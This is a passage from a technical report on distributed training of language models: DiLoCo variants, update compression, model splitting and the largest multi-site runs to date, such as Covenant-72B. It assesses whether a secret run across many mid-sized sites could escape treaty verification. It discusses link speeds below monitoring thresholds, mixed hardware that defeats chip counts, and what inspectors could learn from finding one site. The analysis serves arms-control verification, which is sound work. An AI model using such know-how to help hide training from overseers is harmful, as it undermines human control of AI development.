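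The table converts the split run's compute to local-equivalent compute, which is what a single well-connected cluster would need to reach the same loss. The result is given as a share of the compute the split run used.

| Model size (weights) | Extra loss, 4 replicas | Local-equivalent compute | Extra loss, 8 replicas | Local-equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 2.0% | 66% | 3.9% | 45% |
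| 180 million | 1.1% | 80% | 2.3% | 62% |
| 550 million | 0.7% | 85% | 1.7% | 70% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.5% | 90% | 1.3% | 76% |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 95% | 1.1% | 80% |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | 94% | Not tested | Not tested |

Epoch AI summarises these results as showing that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. That is about right for models of several hundred million weights. At 2.4 billion weights the factor is 1.25 relative to data-parallel training, or about 1.35 relative to a single DiLoCo replica, which did slightly better. Scher and Thiergart assumed that their split run would need 30 per cent more compute, which is close to what Google later measured for eight replicas.

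The extra loss from rare synchronisation clearly shrinks as models grow from 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, and Charles and colleagues expect this to continue. With two replicas, the 4- and 10-billion-weight models did slightly better than with data-parallel training. But with four replicas, the extra loss did not shrink between 2.4 and 10 billion weights. The settings for the larger models were predictions, so better tuning might have helped.

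The conversion also slightly overstates the local-equivalent share for the largest models. Loss falls more slowly as models grow, so at 10 billion weights a given gap in loss represents more compute than the formula implies. With four replicas, the share at that size is probably nearer 92 per cent than 94.

### More replicas

Horoi and colleagues, at universities in Montreal, repeated part of this work on a different collection of text and tested many more replicas. With eight replicas, the extra loss was 2.4 per cent for a 178-million-weight model and 1.6 per cent for a 512-million-weight one, close to Google's 2.3 and 1.7 per cent at similar sizes. The extra loss from using eight replicas at these sizes is therefore well established. The next table shows their results beyond eight replicas, with H at 30 and total computing held constant.

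| Replicas | Extra loss, 178 million weights | Extra loss, 512 million weights | Extra loss, 512 million weights with IsoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.4% | 1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | 4.3% | 2.8% | −0.2% |
| 32 | 6.8% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 128 | 16.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

The loss rises faster with the number of replicas than Google's results suggest. Charles and colleagues at Google used runs with one to eight replicas to fit a formula in which the loss grows in proportion to M^0.0116, where M is the number of replicas. It predicts that the loss with 64 replicas would be 4.9 per cent higher than with one. Horoi and colleagues measured an increase of 8.9 per cent on the 512-million-weight model. Extending the formula to dozens of sites therefore underestimates how much plain DiLoCo raises the loss, at least for small models.

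IsoLoCo greatly reduces the penalty, but the last column understates the penalty that remains. A single cluster could use the same method, and IsoLoCo with one replica also beat data-parallel training. Loss was 4.9 per cent higher with 64 replicas than with one.

The twenty sites in Scher and Thiergart's example fall between the rows for 16 and 32 replicas. By the same conversion to compute, twenty replicas of the 512-million-weight model under plain DiLoCo would do the work of about ten. The penalty would probably be smaller for a frontier model, since it shrinks as model size increases.

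Another reason to expect a smaller loss is that these experiments divided a fixed batch among the replicas. With 128 replicas of the smaller model, each processed only two passages of text per step, so its gradients were very noisy. A site with 5,000 chips would process far more. But nobody in these studies tested a large model with twenty or more replicas.

### Longer intervals

Published results conflict on whether large models can tolerate rare exchanges. Charles and colleagues varied H from 1 to 300 and found that the loss rose with H, except that H = 1 gave the highest loss. The rise was smaller for larger models, so they concluded that large models can synchronise quite infrequently. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, at the decentralised-training company Pluralis Research, found instead that raising H from 100 to 1,000 barely affected a model of 160 million weights but clearly harmed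 models of 600 million and 1.5 billion.

With eight replicas and 10 billion tokens of text, the 1.5-billion-weight model reached a perplexity of 17.53 with data-parallel training, 18.65 with DiLoCo at H = 100, 22.67 at H = 500 and 28.17 at H = 1,000. However, 10 billion tokens was only about 19,000 steps, so at H = 1,000 the replicas synchronised 19 times. Training on 30 billion tokens narrowed the gap with data-parallel training at H = 100 from 6.4 to 4.5 per cent. Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues also used the settings from the original DiLoCo work at every value of H, while Charles and colleagues searched for a new outer learning rate for each one.

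The total number of exchanges may therefore matter as much as the interval between them. DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 steps would allow 470 exchanges even at H = 500. Horoi and colleagues provide some evidence that long intervals can work with proper tuning. On their 178-million-weight model with eight replicas, raising H from 30 to 240 increased the loss by only 2 per cent, though by the same conversion even that is equivalent to wasting about a third of the compute.

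### Quality after fine-tuning

Nearly all of these studies measure the loss at the end of the main training run, but developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) studied both stages using nanochat, a small open-source program for building a chatbot. They trained a model of 550 million weights with eight replicas and H at 100. After the main run, it scored 0.179 on a general benchmark, compared with 0.207 for data-parallel training.

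After fine-tuning, the gap was much wider. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the DiLoCo model scored 25 per cent, no better than guessing, while the data-parallel model scored 33 per cent. Fine-tuning the DiLoCo model with data-parallel training did not help. Acker and colleagues suggest that the replicas had developed incompatible internal representations of language, which later training could not correct.

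This may not be true of DiLoCo in general, because the run seems to have gone unusually badly. Its loss was 0.15 to 0.20 above the data-parallel run's, while Charles and colleagues measured a gap of 0.045 at the same model size and number of replicas, with H at 30. Poor settings could explain much of the difference. If the result did hold in general, a hidden network of sites would produce poor models and treaty partners could worry less.

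Later work at Google also found no such collapse. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which sites do not wait for each other. With eight replicas, it matched data-parallel training on benchmarks at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. The 5-billion-weight model, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, against 70.1 and 58.7 for data-parallel training. Douillard, Rush and colleagues also report that later fine-tuning did not suffer.

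These runs synchronised each part of the model every 24 steps, much more often than Acker and colleagues did. They are stronger evidence that eight well-run sites can produce a good model than that slow connections between the sites would be enough. The largest run trained a model with 9 billion weights, far fewer than the 671 billion in Epoch AI's example.

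## Sending less data, tolerating delays and splitting the model

With DiLoCo, sites exchange data rarely, but each exchange is still as large as the model. The sites stop training during each exchange, and each site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Later methods ease all of these limits but lose some model quality or efficiency.

### Compressing the updates

The simplest way to shrink an update is to write each number with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut the numbers from 32 bits to 4 with no loss of quality, making each update an eighth of the size. In the tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, quality fell sharply below 4 bits. For a model of 2 billion weights, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09 per cent, 2-bit updates by 32 per cent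 and 1-bit updates by 83 per cent.

Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest. It worked badly with DiLoCo at first. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, suspect that DiLoCo's momentum, the running record of past updates, caused this by preserving the few large entries and letting them dominate later rounds. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops that shared record and has each site keep a private record of the changes it has not yet sent, a technique called error feedback.

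In DiLoCo's notation, with eₘ for the private record at site m, which starts at zero, the site computes in each round

Δₘ = θ − θₘ

sₘ = Q(Top-k(βeₘ + Δₘ))

eₘ ← βeₘ + Δₘ − sₘ

The site multiplies its record eₘ by β (0.95) and adds the pseudo-gradient Δₘ. It keeps only the k largest entries of the sum (Top-k), rounds them to a few bits (Q) and sends the result, sₘ. It stores the rest of the sum in eₘ. Every site then averages all the sₘ, multiplies the average by an outer learning rate and subtracts the product from θ.

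For example, suppose a site can send one entry per round, and its training changes one weight by 0.08 and another by 0.03 each round. For two rounds it sends the 0.08, while the unsent change to the other weight grows from 0.03 to 0.0585. In the third round that change reaches 0.0856, which exceeds 0.08, so the site sends it instead. Small, steady changes therefore arrive late but keep most of their effect.

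In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each block. Each entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. This shrinks an update for the whole model from 288 GB to about 2 GB. At 100 Mbit/s, a site can upload that in just over two and a half minutes, compared with more than six hours without compression.

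Downloads are a bigger problem because they grow with the number of sites. In this run, every site downloaded each of the other sites' updates separately. With 20 sites, that is 37 GB per round, which takes 50 minutes at 100 Mbit/s and 10 minutes at 500 Mbit/s. In ordinary DiLoCo, sites can pass running totals to each other, so the traffic per site hardly depends on the number of sites.

Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, over links of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. That is hard to reconcile with 2 GB updates, which would take over two minutes just to upload at 110 Mbit/s. The reported time is therefore weak evidence about how slow a link can be.

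The growth in downloads also limits how much time compression could save in a larger run. With H at 100 and links of 1 Gbit/s, the exchanges for Epoch AI's 671-billion-weight example would take about three years without compression. If the same compression worked at that size, the exchanges among twenty sites would take about 80 days. The total time would fall only fifteenfold, even though each update would be 146 times smaller.

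Compression also affects quality. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 512-million-weight model with eight replicas and H at 15. Sending 3 per cent of the entries gave a loss of 2.70, close to the 2.69 of data-parallel training and better than DiLoCo's 2.76. Sending under 1 per cent raised the loss to 2.79. Rounding to 2 bits did no harm, but rounding to 1 bit raised the loss sharply, to 4.79.

Sites that exchange updates less often need to send more of each update. When H was 100, the best result came from sending 25 per cent of the entries, which is slightly more entries per training step than with H at 15. An operator therefore can't get the full saving from both rarer exchanges and smaller updates without losing quality.

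In these small tests, sending 1.6 per cent of entries, the share behind the 146-fold figure, raised the loss with 16 replicas by 2.6 per cent when H was 15 and by about 8.5 per cent when H was 50. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow, as it does for plain DiLoCo. When H was 50 and 16 replicas sent 6 per cent of entries, the 512-million-weight model had a loss 4.8 per cent above data-parallel training. For a model of 2 billion weights, the gap was under 1 per cent.

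### Streaming DiLoCo

A language model is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the one below. Streaming DiLoCo divides the stack into fragments of a few layers and synchronises them at different times. With two fragments and H at 100, the sites might exchange one fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. The total traffic does not change, but the largest single transfer is smaller. Splitting a 24-layer model into eight fragments makes the largest transfer one-eighth the size.

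The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. Each site's own copy has therefore changed by the time the merged version arrives a few steps later, so the site either replaces its copy with the merged version or blends the two.

Douillard and colleagues combined both changes with 4-bit updates and trained a model of 1 billion weights at H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, its loss was 2.45, the same as for data-parallel training. The replicas exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. They estimated that the run would take 8.75 hours over a 1 Gbit/s link, compared with 1,097 hours for data-parallel training and 6.75 hours with an unlimited link. However, their main experiments used only two replicas, and quality falls as replicas are added.

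The method tolerates only short delays. The loss rose by less than 0.2 per cent with delays of up to ten steps. The researchers recommend delays of at most five steps because longer ones saved little extra time.

Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues tested the overlap without fragments on a model of 1.5 billion weights. The loss jumped at each merge, and training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings recommended for Streaming DiLoCo. They concluded that the fragments are crucial for stability. They also found that a five-step overlap saves almost no time on the slow links they were studying.

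Streaming also works with SparseLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues split a 1-billion-weight model into three fragments, which cut the peak transfer to a third and left the loss unchanged.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the methods described so far, the sites still move in step, so one slow or broken site can hold up the others. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that dependence. Each site is called a learner, and a new central synchroniser keeps the shared copy of the model.

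1. Each learner trains continuously and reports how many steps and tokens it has processed.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. It can allow a short grace period for the others.
3. The synchroniser collects the fragment from the learners that reported and merges their changes, giving more weight to those that processed more text.
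4. It applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragment to every learner, which replaces its own copy.

A learner's weight in the merge is the number of tokens it processes multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that takes 24 steps of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of 24 million. One that takes only 12 such steps gets half that weight. One that takes all 24 steps but has lost half its chips, and so processes 500 tokens per step, gets a quarter.

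The researchers simulated very large clusters to test how well the method copes with hardware failures. They assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so in a cluster of 1.2 million chips one fails every 26 seconds. A failed chip takes its whole group offline for a random length of time. The table shows the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
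|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster that stops until the failed chips return | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One cluster that continues without the failed chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

In simulations with 1.2 million chips, eight learners achieve 88 per cent and a single cluster achieves 58 per cent. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), instead compares the 88 per cent with a weak baseline, the 27 per cent achieved by a cluster that cannot continue without its failed chips.

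The researchers also trained real models on roughly a thousand chips, reproducing the simulated pattern of failures. With eight learners, a model with 5 billion weights scored as well on text benchmarks with failures at the rate simulated for 1.2 million chips as it did without failures. In tests on a smaller model, sixteen learners did slightly worse than eight.

In the earlier example of twenty sites with 5,000 chips each, failures of single chips matter little, because one well-run cluster of 100,000 chips would already spend about 90 per cent of its time on useful work. Losing a whole site matters much more, and the same mechanism handles it. In Google's tests, training continued after entire learners dropped out. A learner that returned copied the current weights and optimiser state from a healthy one before rejoining.

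The learners don't need identical chips either. The tests combined two generations of Google's TPU chips, with the slowest learners 18 per cent behind the fastest, and added random variation in speed. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, 16 per cent of the time was wasted. When it accepted the first learner to report, with no grace period, no time was wasted but the average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period raised the score to 37.0, still with no wasted time.

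An operator can also use chips that are free for only part of a run. In one experiment, researchers started with four learners and raised the number to sixteen for half of the computation. The run took 62 per cent of the time needed with four learners throughout, with no loss of quality.

### Splitting the model itself

All of these methods require each site to hold a full copy of the model, so a site's memory limits the model's size. Training with 32-bit numbers takes about 12 bytes per weight, for the weight itself and the optimiser's two records of its past gradients. A model of 100 billion weights therefore needs about 1,200 GB. Sixteen H100s, the proposed registration threshold, have 1,280 GB in total, so they could barely hold such a model, even before counting working memory. A site of 5,000 H100s has 400,000 GB, about fifty times what the 671-billion-weight model needs.

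Memory is a serious limit for very small sites. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) concludes that a network open to individuals, who do not own large clusters, must split the model among its participants.

The usual way to do this over slow links is pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage. For each small batch of text, a site computes its layers' outputs, called activations, and sends them to the next stage. The gradients then travel back through the stages.

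This traffic is harder to reduce than DiLoCo's because a stage cannot start a batch until the activations arrive, so a site cannot save up its results for 100 steps. Compression is also riskier, since small errors build up as the data passes through more layers.

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues addressed the problem in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) by having several machines hold each stage and sending work to whichever is available. They also pointed out that larger models suffer less from slow links. Epoch AI explains that doubling a model's width (the number of values each layer passes on per token) doubles the traffic but quadruples the computing, so the links have twice as long to carry each unit of data. With 8-bit compression, the system trained a model of over a billion weights on links slower than 200 Mbit/s.

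Pluralis Research took compression much further in its Protocol Models. Each layer adds its result to a running total, which is a list of numbers for each token. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) restricts what the layers may add, so that a much shorter list describes the total exactly. The sending site transmits the short list, and the next site rebuilds the full one from information that every site already has. A hundredfold reduction would shrink a list of 4,096 numbers to about 41.

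These methods restrict the model from the start, so the compression itself loses no information, but the restricted model may not learn as well as an ordinary one. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model with its layers spread over four regions, and it learned as well as one trained over data-centre links. They say that connections of 80 Mbit/s are enough. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on checking the integrity of such training runs, gives a figure of 60 Mbit/s.

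Pluralis then tried the method with volunteers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in which 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. Pluralis split the model into seven stages and put several machines on each. Machines holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background. During the run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

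Per unit of computing speed, the network processed 63 per cent as much text as a cluster of H100s would have, and the model's final loss was close to that of a centralised run. In tests on models of about a billion weights, training still worked when machines differed in speed by a factor of ten. It got worse only when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in the averaging.

The run was small by frontier standards. Its reported speed and efficiency imply a pool equivalent to about 40 H100s, and it used roughly 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the proposed monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP but about 40 times below the threshold for the proposed ban. The run shows that small machines with ordinary internet connections can together train a model too large for any one of them to hold. It does not show that anyone can gather enough of them to train a frontier model.

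### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After the main training run, called pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

This stage is easier to spread out because most of the computing goes into writing the attempts, and the machines that write them do not need to communicate with each other. They download the model, and occasionally new weights, and send back text, which is tiny by comparison. Epoch AI explains that they can use a version two to five updates old, so they can keep working while the next version arrives.

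The largest example Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025 was Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped train a model with 32 billion weights. The machines that wrote attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the weights.

An evader would still need a pretrained model, but anyone can download one with open weights. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit on further training of an existing model, which matters for this reason. Even so, inspectors may struggle to tell a model writing attempts from one answering users' questions, because both do the same kind of work.

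### What changes for a verifier

A limit on connection speed now gives verifiers little assurance. In Google's simulation of eight data centres, data-parallel training needed links of 198 Gbit/s, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gbit/s, far below the draft agreement's threshold of 25 Gbit/s. However, the simulated model had only 5 billion weights. A model a hundred times larger would need links a hundred times faster unless each step took longer or the sites exchanged updates less often or compressed them more. The largest models may therefore still need connections fast enough for verifiers to notice.

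Training can run on mixed hardware, so verifiers can't rely on spotting a bulk order of one new type of chip. An operator could combine older chips with newer ones or add machines for a few weeks. Any count of a state's chips would have to include older generations too.

Finding a site would also do less damage to a secret run. If inspectors closed one of twenty equal sites, the run would lose about 5 per cent of its computing power and could continue. Finding one would still be valuable, because a DiLoCo site holds a full copy of the model, whereas a site in a split-model network holds only its own layers. In Google's design, each learner also records the latest progress it knows of at every other learner. If an operator used Google's software, inspectors could use that record to work out how many sites they had yet to find.

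## The largest distributed training runs to date

Most of the tests described so far used models of a few billion weights or fewer, and often simulated the distance between sites. Developers have also trained larger models across real distances. Start-ups have pooled independently owned machines over the internet, with very little computing power at each site, and large technology companies have linked a few big data centres. The run Scher and Thiergart imagined, hidden from satellites by spreading it across twenty mid-sized sites, would fall between these two approaches.

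### Small sites joined over the internet

Training a model that uses all its weights on every token takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so anyone who knows the model's size and the amount of training text can estimate its training compute.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 sites trained it at once, each with eight H100s. They used DiLoCo with H = 100 and 8-bit updates. Each site trained alone for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates with the others for about 8, so the chips computed for 82 per cent of the time.

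Lidin and colleagues later compared INTELLECT-1 with LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta trained in one data centre with about 40 per cent more compute. INTELLECT-1 was within two points on four of seven benchmarks and six to ten points behind on the rest, including MMLU (32.7 against 41.7). Epoch AI found its overall ability similar to that of a small Qwen model trained at about the same time with about as much compute. Both comparisons suggest that distributed training modestly reduced the model's ability, but the models compared were not trained on the same text.

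Nous Research's 40-billion-weight model, Consilience, did much worse. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, which took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is five times the compute of INTELLECT-1, yet Consilience scored lower on all seven benchmarks. Its MMLU score of 24.2 is no better than guessing. Unlike DiLoCo, its training method exchanges heavily compressed updates at every step.

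The method isn't necessarily the cause of the weaker result. Lidin and colleagues describe the project as ongoing, and the training text included computer code and web pages in many languages, which do little to improve scores on English general-knowledge tests. Still, a verifier who knew only the compute of these two runs would have ranked the models in the wrong order.

Pluralis-8B, the volunteer run described earlier, used the smallest sites, and the company asked for connections of 200 Mbit/s. The run was less decentralised than one would expect from the number of volunteers. According to Avraham and colleagues, a central service admitted each machine, could check its memory, connection and software, and chose which part of the model it would hold. Pluralis's own machines did the averaging.

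INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's reinforcement-learning run, involved more than twice as many machines, but most of them only generated attempts at solving problems, so the number is weak evidence of how many sites can pretrain a model together. The company trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

### Covenant-72B

The largest of these internet runs by compute finished in March 2026. Covenant AI trained a model of 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. Each round had at most 20 contributing sites and an average of 16.9, and at least 70 sites contributed at some point. All updates passed through a commercial storage service, so the sites needed no direct connections to each other.

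In each round the sites trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Each site processed 11.8 million tokens per round, so 17 sites would have needed about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days without interruptions.

Lidin and colleagues report 94.5 per cent utilisation, but that figure only measures the share of time not spent on exchanges. Based on their settings, each chip completed about 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, less than a quarter of a B200's top speed at 16-bit precision, compared with about half in a well-run data centre. At the speed assumed in the earlier table of thresholds, 100 H100s in one room would have done the same work in 55 days.

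The model's quality was close to that of centrally trained models of its size. It scored 67.1 on MMLU. K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained with slightly more compute in a single cluster, scored 65.5, and LLaMA-2-70B, which used nearly twice as much compute, scored 65.6. The model beat K2 on three of the seven benchmarks and lost on four.

These scores can't show how much compute distributed training wasted, because Covenant AI used different training text than Meta used for LLaMA-2. Some of it came from a carefully filtered web collection that did not exist when Meta trained its model, and better text can raise scores even if the training method is inefficient. Only a centralized run on the same text could separate the two effects, and nobody has published one at this size.

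The result does show that a model trained this way can remain capable after fine-tuning, which was in some doubt after a DiLoCo model fell to chance on MMLU in the nanochat experiment. The chat version of Covenant-72B scored 67.4 on MMLU, against 67.9 for K2's chat version. It did much worse on school mathematics problems (63.9 against 79.0) but better on harder ones (26.3 against 19.1). In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark judged it a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

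A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so eight of them come to about 18 H100-equivalents. This put each site just above the registration threshold of 16 in the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, while an INTELLECT-1 site, with eight, was below it. The run's total compute was about half the proposed ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* gives the rental price of such a site as about $50 an hour, so 17 of them for 80 days would cost only around $1.6 million.

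Macrocosmos, another company in this field, objects that few volunteers can afford that price and that every site in Covenant's design must hold the whole model. Its own distributed project, Orion-100B, has 100 billion weights, but it would have to train on about 800 billion tokens to match the compute used for Covenant-72B.

The network behind Covenant-72B plans to train a model about fourteen times larger, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). If the model used all its weights on every token, training would take about 12,000 GB of memory at each site, while eight B200s have about 1,500 GB. The network would then need much bigger sites or a way to split the model.

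### Large sites joined by fast links

Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, on 3,072 chips split equally between data centres in Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back. Together, the two sites processed over 96 per cent as much text per second as the same number of chips in one place.

Nvidia achieved this without DiLoCo. The sites exchanged gradients at every step, but each site first combined its own chips' gradients, so it sent only one set over the long link, in pieces, while the chips kept computing. The copies of the model never drift apart, so there is no reason to expect a loss of quality. But the method needs a fast link. At 16 bits per number, this model's gradient is 5.4 trillion bits, so if each step took ten seconds, the link would have to carry over 500 Gbit/s in each direction.

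Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo over much slower connections. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, eight learners trained a 12-billion-weight model from four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Douillard gives the link speed as 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training ran about as fast as with all eight learners in one data centre, and more than 20 times faster than data-parallel training over the same links. The researchers call the second comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning data-parallel training over that distance would reserve more bandwidth. This run tested speed; the evidence that eight learners match data-parallel quality comes from Google's other runs, which used models of at most 9 billion weights.

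Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result on public supercomputers. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, they used a DiLoCo-style method to train a model of 0.6 billion weights on three machines up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. Snellius has Nvidia chips and the other two have AMD chips. In a 23.8-hour test, sites dropped out four times, but the system did not lose or repeat any training data.

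However, the model's perplexity was 34.7, against 28.2 for a centralized run, which is a 6 per cent higher loss. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo, the three machines did the work of a single cluster with less than a third of their compute. Google had measured an extra loss of only 0.7 per cent with four replicas at nearly the same model size, so the settings or the hardware probably contributed more to the gap than splitting the run did. Palanciyan and colleagues call their system "operational rather than competitive". Published efficiency figures come from experts who tuned every setting, and someone hiding a run may not match them.

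Frontier developers have split runs between big sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Lockwood, in *multicluster training*, quotes an OpenAI paper in which the machines for one job fill most of a data centre, or several data centres on the same power grid. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sets out a design for a 10 GW run spread over sites near 23 gas power stations, connected by 4,800 km of optical fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. But the sites would average over 400 MW each, more than forty times the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

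### Three kinds of scale

The table lists the runs with published details. "Speed test" means the developer reported training speed but did not present a finished model.

| Run | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Sites | Chips per site | Links between sites | Result against central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | 8 H100s | Internet | Slightly to clearly behind LLaMA-2-7B |
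| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | — | — | Internet | Far behind; MMLU at chance |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines in total | Mostly consumer cards | 200 Mbit/s | Loss close to a central run |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 17 on average | 8 or more B200s | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | MMLU 67.1, against 65.5 for K2 |
| Three supercomputers | 0.6 billion | — | 3 | — | — | Perplexity 34.7, against 28.2 |
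| Google, four regions | 12 billion | Speed test | 8 | — | 2–5 Gbit/s | Same speed as in one data centre |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | Speed test | 2 | 1,536 | Long-distance data centre network | 96% of single-site speed |

A distributed run can set a record for total compute, number of sites, or how small each site was, and headlines tend to merge these. GPT-4.5 probably used far more compute than anything in the table, but at sites too conspicuous to go unnoticed. Pluralis-8B used more sites, and smaller ones, than any other pretraining run here, and had the lowest compute of those with a published total.

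None of these runs is strong on all three measures, and the gaps between them matter to a verifier:

- Twenty sites with thousands of chips each. Covenant-72B had about the right number of sites, with eight chips at most of them. Nvidia had 1,536 chips per site, but only two sites.
- More than 10^24 FLOP over ordinary internet connections. Covenant-72B reached about half of that.
- A model of several hundred billion weights over slow links, with a known quality. Nvidia's model was large enough, but its method needs a very fast link.
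- Very small sites and frontier-scale compute. Pluralis-8B would have needed nearly 4,000 times its compute to reach 10^26 FLOP.

The first gap is probably the easiest to close, since that would mean combining things that different teams have already done separately. The last looks much harder, because a network of single graphics cards would need an enormous number of them. All of these developers worked in the open, and most published their results to attract attention or recruits, so these runs provide no evidence of how secrecy would affect training.

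### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pretraining runs, carried out by networks of independent contributors, had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than was used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute in the largest decentralised projects had risen 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would close around the middle of 2031.

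Covenant-72B is the first test of the trend, and it fell short. Another 20-fold increase on the top of Epoch AI's range would mean a run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, about 25 times what Covenant-72B used. To reach that, a 100-billion-weight model would have to train on 20 trillion tokens, nearly twenty times as much text as Covenant AI used. One year with so few runs is a short test, but it gives no reason to expect the gap to close sooner.

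Epoch AI does not think that slow connections are the obstacle to larger runs. It estimated that known techniques for shrinking updates would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1. A model that size would warrant training on about eight times as much text, so training compute could rise about 64-fold. Exchanging updates while training continues would allow about another fourfold increase. Covenant-72B has only partly borne out the first step. It was 7.2 times larger than INTELLECT-1 but trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only eight times as much compute.

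Adding sites also wastes compute. Epoch AI extrapolated from Google's results for eight replicas and found that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Plain DiLoCo would probably need even more, because Horoi and colleagues measured steeper losses in small models.

Epoch AI's main doubt is whether such networks can gather enough chips. The world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and the largest data centre held about 300,000 of them, under 2 per cent. Many of the rest must sit idle at times, but their owners might not lend them. Epoch AI used two precedents to estimate how many owners might.

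Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and other frontier models of the previous generation. This estimate is generous because it assumes that volunteers would sustain the peak rate throughout and that their machines would be as efficient at training a model as at simulating proteins.

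Bitcoin shows how much investment a decentralised network can attract if it pays its members well. Epoch AI calculated from the network's size and one mining company's building costs that Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. That sum would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Mining machines can't train a model, and no AI network has yet offered returns like Bitcoin's.

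From these precedents, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, allowing runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025. Growth at the current rate could therefore last another three to six years. Epoch AI concluded that such networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, partly because the frontier would also keep advancing.

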